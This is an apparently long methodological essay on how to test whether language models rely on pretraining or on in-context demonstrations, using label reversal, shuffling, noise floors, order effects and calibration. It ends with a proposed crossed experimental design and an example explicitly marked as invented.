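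That depends on which tasks the learner considers. Pretraining text contains many codes and invented names, so "each text gets an arbitrary word" is a reasonable hypothesis. Suppose this hypothesis gives each of the five words a 10% chance of being the next label and leaves the other half for words not yet seen. If the usual animal task gives each nonsense word a chance of one in 1,000, every demonstration favours the arbitrary-word hypothesis by 100 to 1. Eight demonstrations favour it by 10¹⁶ to 1, which makes "dog" very improbable. The nonsense result counts against a version of the theory that allows only meaningful tasks, but not against Bayesian accounts in general.

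Liu also describes the demonstrated labels as an "exhaustive answer vocabulary". This seems too strong, because the models assigned from a third to more than half of the probability to other words.

Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. But Bayes' rule specifies only the result, not the order of the steps. In log odds, the rule adds a prior to the evidence. If the middle layers contribute 4 in favour of "dog" and later layers contribute 6 in favour of "cat", the running total favours "dog" first and then "cat". The lens would show this as an override, even though the model had only added the two contributions.

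Liu puts less emphasis on another result that is harder for Bayesian accounts to explain. One correctly labelled demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. This is an extreme form of the preference for recent demonstrations that Kossen and colleagues found.

### Separate heads for recognition and learning

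If the usual answer and the demonstrated one can appear at different layers, different components may produce them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (September 2025) looked for attention heads that specialize in task recognition or task learning. They tested six models with 3 to 34 billion weights on seven datasets, using eight demonstrations.

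Their method treats a head's output as an arrow in a space where every possible answer has its own direction. The directions for "positive" and "negative" span a plane. A head's recognition score is the length of its arrow's shadow on that plane, so it is high for a head that promotes or suppresses the label words strongly. The learning score measures how far the shadow points towards the correct label and away from the wrong one:

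learning score = (push towards the correct label − push towards the wrong label) / recognition score

Suppose the two label directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A head that pushes both labels up by 3 has a recognition score of √18, or about 4.2, and a learning score of 0. A head that pushes the correct label up by 1 and the wrong one down by 1 scores √2, or about 1.4, on both measures. The first head makes the model answer with a label, and the second helps it choose the right one.

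Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads on each score, mainly in Llama3-8B, where that is about 30 of 1,024. They tracked accuracy and the share of answers that belonged to the label set at all:

| Heads removed | Answers within the label set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition heads | Fell from nearly 100% to about 20% | Fell drastically |
| Learning heads | Fell by only about 10% | Fell by about 30% |

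Without its learning heads, the model mostly still gave a valid label but was much worse at choosing the right one. The researchers also scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no usable link between text and label to learn. Removing the learning heads then barely affected performance, while removing the recognition heads still severely reduced it.

Part of this result follows from how Yang and colleagues selected the heads. They chose recognition heads because those heads act strongly on the label words, so the model would be expected to stop producing label words without them. Removing the heads may also have damaged the model more generally. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that removing five selected heads reliably harmed a copying task, but could not show convincingly that the harm was specific to copying. Yang and colleagues have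 stronger evidence that the harm was specific, because removing the two sets of heads produced two different kinds of failure.

The score used to identify "learning heads" does not establish that they learn from the demonstrations. With correctly labelled reviews, pretraining and the demonstrations support the same answer, so a head that supplies the model's usual prediction for the query would also get a high learning score. The learning heads also attended mostly to the query, while the recognition heads attended more to the demonstrated labels.

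In the check with reversed labels, removing the learning heads now raised accuracy, while removing the recognition heads still drove it close to zero. The meaning of that rise depends on the answer key. If the key was the original one, the learning heads had been carrying the reversed rule from the demonstrations, though a score below chance would also rise if the model merely returned to guessing. If the key was reversed too, the learning heads had been carrying the model's usual judgement, which lowered accuracy. The check supports a separation between choosing a label and knowing the label set, but it doesn't cleanly separate the influence of the demonstrations from that of pretraining.

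### Competition during pretraining

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the two abilities across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract labels. They counted two successive checkpoints as showing competition if one accuracy rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point.

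By this measure, the two abilities competed in 37.5% of the intervals between successive checkpoints in Pythia-6.9B and 56% in MiniCPM-2B. These shares are weak evidence of competition, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The shares also depend on how many checkpoints the researchers compared. For Pythia-6.9B, the share was 12.5% with eight checkpoints and 53% with 32.

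Models with more intense competition tended to be worse at in-context learning once fully trained, with a correlation of −0.591. If this was calculated from the eight models in the main comparison, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the abilities are partly separate. Wang and colleagues combined the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints for the same queries, one with random labels in its prompt and the other with abstract labels. Choosing the best checkpoint for each ability gave 56.3% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary model with correct labels. Even randomly chosen checkpoints reached 52.7%, so most of the gain came from combining two predictions rather than from selecting the best checkpoints. The two kinds of prompt evidently supply partly different information.

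### When a demonstration resembles the query

The balance between pretraining and the prompt's examples can also change from one query to the next. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) place prompts in a "coordinate system" based on whether the model recognizes the task and whether any demonstration resembles the query.

The recognition score comes from applying the logit lens to the labels in the demonstrations. For a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, the score is 1 divided by the best rank the lens gives the word "capital" at "Berlin" in any layer. "Capital" ranked first at layer 17, for a score of 1. When "bar" and "foo" replaced the two cities, the score dropped to 0.

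Their experiments on eight models, with up to 40 billion weights, led to this account:

| | A demonstration resembles the query | No demonstration resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognized | The model uses its prior and the similar demonstration's label | The model relies mainly on its prior |
| Task not recognized | The model copies the similar demonstration's label | The model often repeats the first demonstration's label |

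Zhao and colleagues tested models on a task they recognized, classifying SST-2 film reviews, by putting the query itself among six demonstrations with a false label. Smaller models tended to copy the false label, while larger ones relied more on what they had learned in pretraining. On tasks the models did not recognize, the larger models copied the false label more often.

The result for recognized tasks is compatible with the 2023 finding by Wei and colleagues that larger models follow reversed labels more. They reversed every label, which supplies a new rule. A single false label looks more like a mistake, so keeping the usual answer is a sensible response to the prompt as a whole.

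The recognition score is only a proxy, since a model could recognize a task without ranking one particular word highly. Still, the results suggest that a model's reliance on its prior can vary with how closely the nearest demonstration matches the query.

### Two influences on one answer

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* traces how pretraining and the examples in the prompt can both influence the answer to the same query. In three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, attention heads in the middle layers record the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. Heads in the upper layers compare the class of the query with these records and copy the labels of the examples that match. When the labels are ordinary words, this process carries the examples' influence on the model's preference between labels, while the influence of the words' meanings comes from elsewhere in the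 network.

With reversed labels, Qwen3-4B had a push of 2.87 towards the demonstrated label and 2.52 towards the usual one, in natural log odds. The difference was 0.35, or odds of about 1.4 to 1. The smallest model in the same family had a similar preference, 0.32, when the labels were arbitrary symbols and word meaning provided little opposing push. Qwen3-4B's odds were close to even because two strong influences nearly cancelled, while the smaller model's one main influence was weak.

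Instruction tuning made both pushes in Qwen3-4B about 2.5 times as large, at 7.30 and 6.75, but barely changed their ratio. An experimenter who checked only which label the model chose could have missed this change.

Cancellation can also mislead ablation studies by hiding the effects of heads that matter. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied models that had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers from four demonstrations. In the smallest model, removing one group of heads lowered the preference for the correct answer by 0.25 and removing another group raised it by 0.29, but removing both had almost no effect.

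Pretraining and the demonstrations can both influence the model's answer for a single review, so the answer may not come from just one of them. The label-reversal test shows which influence was stronger. When both influences are strong and almost equal, one more demonstration or a slightly clearer review could change the answer without much change in how the model reached it.

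## What a before-and-after comparison can establish

Counting changed answers is useful only if different kinds of model would produce different counts, so it helps to work out how many answers some very simple models would change.

### Four idealised models

Suppose that half of the test reviews are positive and that every prompt has nine demonstrations, so one label is always more common than the other. Four imaginary models take the test:

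- The prior-only model labels the query from pretraining and ignores the demonstrations.
- The mapping-only model applies the link between texts and labels that the demonstrations show.
- The copying model gives whichever label is most common in the demonstrations.
- The constant model gives the same answer every time.

We assume that the prior-only and mapping-only models use the words of the query but not their order, and that both get 90% of the reviews right with ordinary labels. With abstract labels, the experimenter reassigns the symbols for every prompt, as Pan and colleagues did.

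| Model | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Agreement after shuffling | Agreement after reversal | Accuracy, abstract labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Mapping only | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Copying | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Constant | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Shuffling gives the same result for all four models. It wouldn't separate the prior-only model from the mapping-only model even if both were equally sensitive to word order, because shuffling doesn't change where a model gets its rule for labelling reviews.

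After reversal, the mapping-only and copying models change every answer, while the prior-only and constant models change none. Reversal therefore distinguishes the mapping-only model from the prior-only one, but it can't identify either on its own. Accuracy with abstract labels distinguishes the mapping-only model from the others, and accuracy with ordinary labels distinguishes the prior-only model from the constant one.

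Real models can behave partly like the copying model. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had LLaMA-3.1-8B judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They kept the 200 answers the same and varied the four demonstrations in the prompt. The model accepted 58.0% of the answers when one demonstration had the label "Yes", about 55% when two did and 86.0% when three did. Human annotators accepted 56.5%. A majority of "No" labels did not lower the acceptance rate in the same way, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to the model's existing tendency towards "Yes".

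At least 28% of the judge's verdicts must have differed between the prompt with one "Yes" and the prompt with three. Label balance may not explain all of that difference, because the two prompts also contained different examples and a different mix of question types. Still, reversing the labels in a one-"Yes" prompt produces a three-"Yes" prompt, so many verdicts could change even if the judge had learned nothing about which answers deserve a "Yes". Using equal numbers of each label avoids this problem. The experimenter should also vary which label comes last, because a model may copy the most recent one.

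### The noise floor

Some answers change when the same prompt is run again. Experimenters usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model in theory always picks the most probable one.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran each few-shot prompt ten times at temperature 0. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the Navigate questions, but on only 50.0% of the college mathematics questions. Llama-3-70B did so on 25.0% of the mathematics questions. Requiring all ten answers to match is a strict standard. If each run on a two-label task independently gave an unusual answer 2% of the time, all ten runs would match on about 82% of the questions, but any given two would match on about 96%.

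The variation seems to come largely from the optimisations companies use to serve many users efficiently. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without these optimisations, its output was the same every time. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched once the calculations no longer depended on which other requests the system was processing. Zheng and colleagues used their own hardware, so this source of noise was probably small in their tests, but they don't report rerunning the unchanged prompts to confirm this.

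A rerun allows a rough correction. Let d be the share of answers that differ between the original and changed prompts, n the share that differ between two runs of the original prompt, and f the share that the change really switched. If there are two labels and noise affects all reviews equally, then

d = f(1 − n) + (1 − f)n

f = (d − n) / (1 − 2n)

Reversing the aspect sentiments changed at most 29% of Gemma-2 27B's answers. The reversal itself switched about 28% if a rerun without it would have changed 2%, or about 24% if a rerun would have changed 10%. These corrections are approximate because noise mostly affects borderline reviews.

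The correction can reverse a comparison between models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) measured how many answers changed when the models received different labelled examples:

| Model | Answers changed by new examples | Compared with a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.8% | 3.4–4.5 times as many |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6.9% | 3.4–4.5 times as many |
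| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 1.2–1.3 times as many |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.4% | 1.2–1.3 times as many |

Compared with a plain rerun, the new examples raised the share of changed answers by about five percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about three for GPT-5.4. Without that correction, GPT-5.4 looks about twice as sensitive to its examples as Claude, because a plain rerun would have changed 11% to 12% of its answers and no more than 2% of Claude's. The reruns took place 15 days later, so some of the changes they showed may come from updates by the companies.

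#### Changes that shouldn't matter

Reordering the demonstrations can have a much larger effect. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put the same four film reviews from SST-2 in all 24 possible orders. GPT-2 and GPT-3 models scored over 85% with some orders and close to 50% with others. Most of the bad orders made a model give one label far too often. The largest GPT-3 model's scores varied much less on SST-2, though not on every task.

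Recent models vary less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on topic classification, mathematics and general knowledge, using ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the set changed. For Gemma-2 2B, one of the models in the sentiment study, the figures were 2.0 and 2.1.

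Accuracy can change only slightly even when many individual answers change. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same block of five demonstrations to different places in the prompt. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights sorted news articles by topic, this changed up to 45.5% of its answers. On MNLI, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt, which holds general instructions, changed over 20% of answers for the Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights and under 10% for the one with 70 billion.

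Abstract labels don't remove order effects. Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, reordered five demonstrations and compared the models' internal states just before the answer. Prompts with the same first or last demonstration tended to produce similar states, even when strings such as "a b c" and "x y z" replaced the sentiment labels. The similarity was usually greater when they shared the first.

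A single choice of demonstrations can also make an effect look much larger than it is. In the video study by Ahmad and colleagues, the best of five one-shot prompts raised measured accuracy by 16.09 points over zero-shot, but the average gain was only 5.88 points. With a standard deviation of 6.81 points across the five prompts, the test statistic is

t = 5.88 / (6.81 / √5) = 1.93

If the demonstrations had no effect on average, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight.

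How much change counts as noise depends on the claim being tested. Label reversal keeps the texts and their order fixed, so if it changes more answers than rerunning the same prompt does, the new labels must have caused the difference. To show that the model responded to the reversed rule rather than to just any change in the prompt, the experimenter also needs to compare the reversal with harmless changes, such as reordering correctly labelled demonstrations.

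This comparison is necessary at every prompt length, because sensitivity to order can change with the number of demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that order mattered most in two-label tasks with few demonstrations and very little with many. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found a similar decline on tasks without reasoning, but on reasoning tasks order mattered more as demonstrations were added. Zheng and colleagues' prompts included written reasoning, so agreement under reversal could have fallen partly because the models became more sensitive to any change as demonstrations were added. Reordering the correct demonstrations in prompts with four and twelve of them would test this.

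### Label bias and calibration

A model can favour one label even when its input is uninformative. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) distinguish three sources of this bias: the label words themselves, the demonstrations, and the typical vocabulary of the task. GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when its query consisted of random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words came from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection.

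Such a model may call nearly every tweet hateful, whether the demonstrations are ordinary or reversed. Its high agreement would look like strong reliance on pretrained knowledge about hate speech, but it would be behaving more like the constant model. The same bias may explain why three of Krishna Kumar's models scored about 41% on hate speech without demonstrations. A model that called almost everything hateful would get that score if about 41% of the posts were hateful.

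Calibration tries to remove the bias. Fei and colleagues measure the average probability of each label for random words from the task, P̄(y | D), where D stands for the demonstrations. They then choose

answer = argmax over y of P(y | D, x) / P̄(y | D)

Suppose a model gives a tweet a probability of 0.80 for "hate" and 0.20 for "neutral", and gives random words from the task 0.95 and 0.05. Dividing the tweet's probabilities by those for the random words gives 0.84 and 4, so the calibrated answer is "neutral". On three tweet datasets with strong bias, this calibration raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 50.8 to 64.2 with eight demonstrations. An earlier method, contextual calibration, used a supposedly neutral query such as "N/A" instead of random words, and scored 48.4. On sentiment tasks, "N/A" had its own bias, which pushed answers towards "positive".

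In a reversal test, the experimenter has to measure the model's bias toward certain labels separately for the original and reversed prompts, because the demonstrations affect it. Calibration then removes much of the effect of copying a common label and leaves the part of the answer that depends on the review.

Calibration doesn't always work. Lu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy, but scores still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), contextual calibration repaired only 16 of 45 cases in which one of five models had collapsed onto a single label. It is safer to report results both with and without calibration.

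*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the length of a label can also create bias, so abstract labels should all have the same number of tokens.

### What agreement leaves out

Agreement between a model's answers before and after a change can be high just because the reviews are easy. If the model's accuracy is a₁ before the change and a₂ after it, agreement must lie between a₁ + a₂ − 1 and 1 − |a₁ − a₂|. With accuracies of 95% and 93%, at least 88% of the answers must match, while with 60% both times, agreement could be from 20% to 100%.

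The larger models in the study by Zheng and colleagues scored above 95% with ordinary prompts. If shuffling did not lower their accuracy much, their answers before and after shuffling could have differed on only a few items. Their measured accuracy may also be too high, because the correct answers were estimated by a vote among the models that gave better performers more weight. A large model's accuracy therefore partly measured agreement with its own vote.

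Agreement, like accuracy, doesn't measure changes in confidence. A model's answer changes only if its top choice loses its lead over the runner-up. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) describes this condition in models altered to use less memory, but it applies here too. Suppose a model gives one review a 98% chance of being positive, or log odds of 3.9. If reversed demonstrations subtract 3 from the log odds, the chance falls to 71% and the answer stays "positive". For a review that starts at 60%, subtracting only 0.5 changes the answer. A collection with many borderline reviews can therefore show more changed answers, even if the demonstrations affect every review less.

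The agreement rate also depends on how the experimenter treats unusable answers. Suppose that for 30 of 100 reviews at least one of the two runs gives no recognisable label, and that the two answers match for 63 of the other 70. Agreement is 90% if the experimenter drops the unusable pairs and 63% if the experimenter counts them as disagreements. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, exclude answers outside the label set and check separately that models don't always give the same label. Ahmad and colleagues counted unusable verdicts as rejections, then dropped them as a check, and the ranking of their prompts within each condition stayed the same. Reporting the result both ways, with the number of unusable answers, lets a reader see whether the choice matters.

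#### Stably wrong, or changed in the wrong direction

A model's answers before and after a change can agree closely even when many of them are wrong, and they can be about equally accurate even when the answers themselves differ. Weber and colleagues, for example, found two groups of highly accurate instructions that led to different answers.

Changed answers also need sorting by direction. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts answers that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and these have opposite meanings in a reversal test. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 reviews right, and reversing the labels changes 30 of its answers. Agreement is 70% in both of these cases:

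| Answers that changed | Accuracy after reversal | New answers that match the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 right to wrong | 50% | 30 |
| 15 right to wrong, 15 wrong to right | 80% | 15 |

In the upper row, every changed answer moved to the correct label under the reversed rule. In the lower row, half of the changed answers moved to the ordinary correct label, as we would expect if the demonstrations had only made the model's answers less stable.

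### Crossing the two tests

A better experiment would combine both tests. It would present each query intact and shuffled, and test each version without demonstrations and with demonstrations whose labels are correct, random, reversed or abstract.

Using 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 demonstrations, with ten random draws at each number, gives 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 prompts with demonstrations, plus one without. Running each prompt with both versions of the query gives 402 conditions, or 201,000 answers for 500 reviews. That is manageable for short classifications, though the longest prompts would take the most computation.

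A few details matter:

- Within a draw, the texts and their order should stay the same for every kind of label.
- Correct and reversed prompts should have equal numbers of each label.
- The instruction should not define what the labels mean, because it would then support the prior against the reversed demonstrations.
- The experimenter should repeat some runs exactly, and reorder some correct demonstrations, to measure the noise floor.
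- Random words from the reviews should also serve as queries, both for calibration and to detect a model that ignores the query.

*Mind the instructions* (2023), by Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, used a crossed design of this kind to compare 1,536 combinations of models and prompt features on the same 600 items. The researchers explain that testing one feature at a time can mislead because a feature that helps in some settings and harms in others may have an average effect close to zero. In their clearest example, calibration lowered average accuracy in all but the smallest models, but its effect depended on eight other features or combinations of features, and in some settings it produced the best results.

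### An invented example

The following results are invented. They show the accuracy of two models with 32 demonstrations, averaged over ten draws and scored against the original labels, or against the matching symbol for abstract labels:

| Demonstrations | Model A, intact | Model A, shuffled | Model B, intact | Model B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Correct | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
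| Random labels | 80% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Reversed labels | 30% | 35% | 30% | 23% |
| Abstract labels | 85% | 75% | 85% | 75% |

The two models have the same scores on intact reviews. Both score 85% with abstract labels, so they can learn from the pairs in the prompt. Both score 80% with random labels, where a model relying only on the pairs would score about 50%, so they also use their priors. With reversed labels, their accuracy falls far below 50%, which means that they usually follow the demonstrations when these conflict with their priors. The ordinary shuffling test doesn't distinguish the models either, because both fall from 90% to 80% with correct labels.

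They differ when the review is shuffled and the labels are reversed. The simplest way to measure this interaction is to subtract accuracy with reversed labels from accuracy with correct labels. For model A, the difference falls from 60 points with intact reviews to 45 with shuffled ones, which seems to show that it relies less on the demonstrations after shuffling.

That conclusion would be wrong. Shuffling also made the reviews harder to classify, which leaves less accuracy for the reversal to destroy. The earlier formula for the share of answers that switched, f = (a − a′) / (2a − 1), takes this into account:

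| Model | Intact reviews | Shuffled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 80 = 75% | 45 / 60 = 75% |
| B | 60 / 80 = 75% | 57 / 60 = 95% |

Model A follows the reversed labels equally often whether or not the review is shuffled, so shuffling only made the reviews harder to read. Model B follows them more often when the review is shuffled, as we would expect if shuffling weakens the influence of pretraining and makes the model rely more on the demonstrations. Model B's larger drop with random labels, from 80% to 60%, supports this interpretation.

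The variation across the ten draws shows whether model B's 20-point rise could be noise. If the rise has a standard deviation of 8 points across the draws, its standard error is 8 / √10, or about 2.5 points, so the rise is about eight times the standard error. The sample size is ten, rather than the thousands of answers, because all the answers within a draw share the same demonstrations.

### How far a result applies

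The result of even a careful experiment applies only to the model, task, label words and numbers of demonstrations tested. Lu and colleagues found an order of four demonstrations that gave 88.7% accuracy in one GPT-2 model and 51.6% in a smaller one. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another set. Pan and colleagues found that even a seemingly meaningless label word, "0", matters.

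If model B were real, its results would show that, with those labels and 32 demonstrations, it relied more on the demonstrations for scrambled reviews than for intact ones. They would not show what it does with two demonstrations or with reviews that contain no emotional words, and another model could behave like model A.
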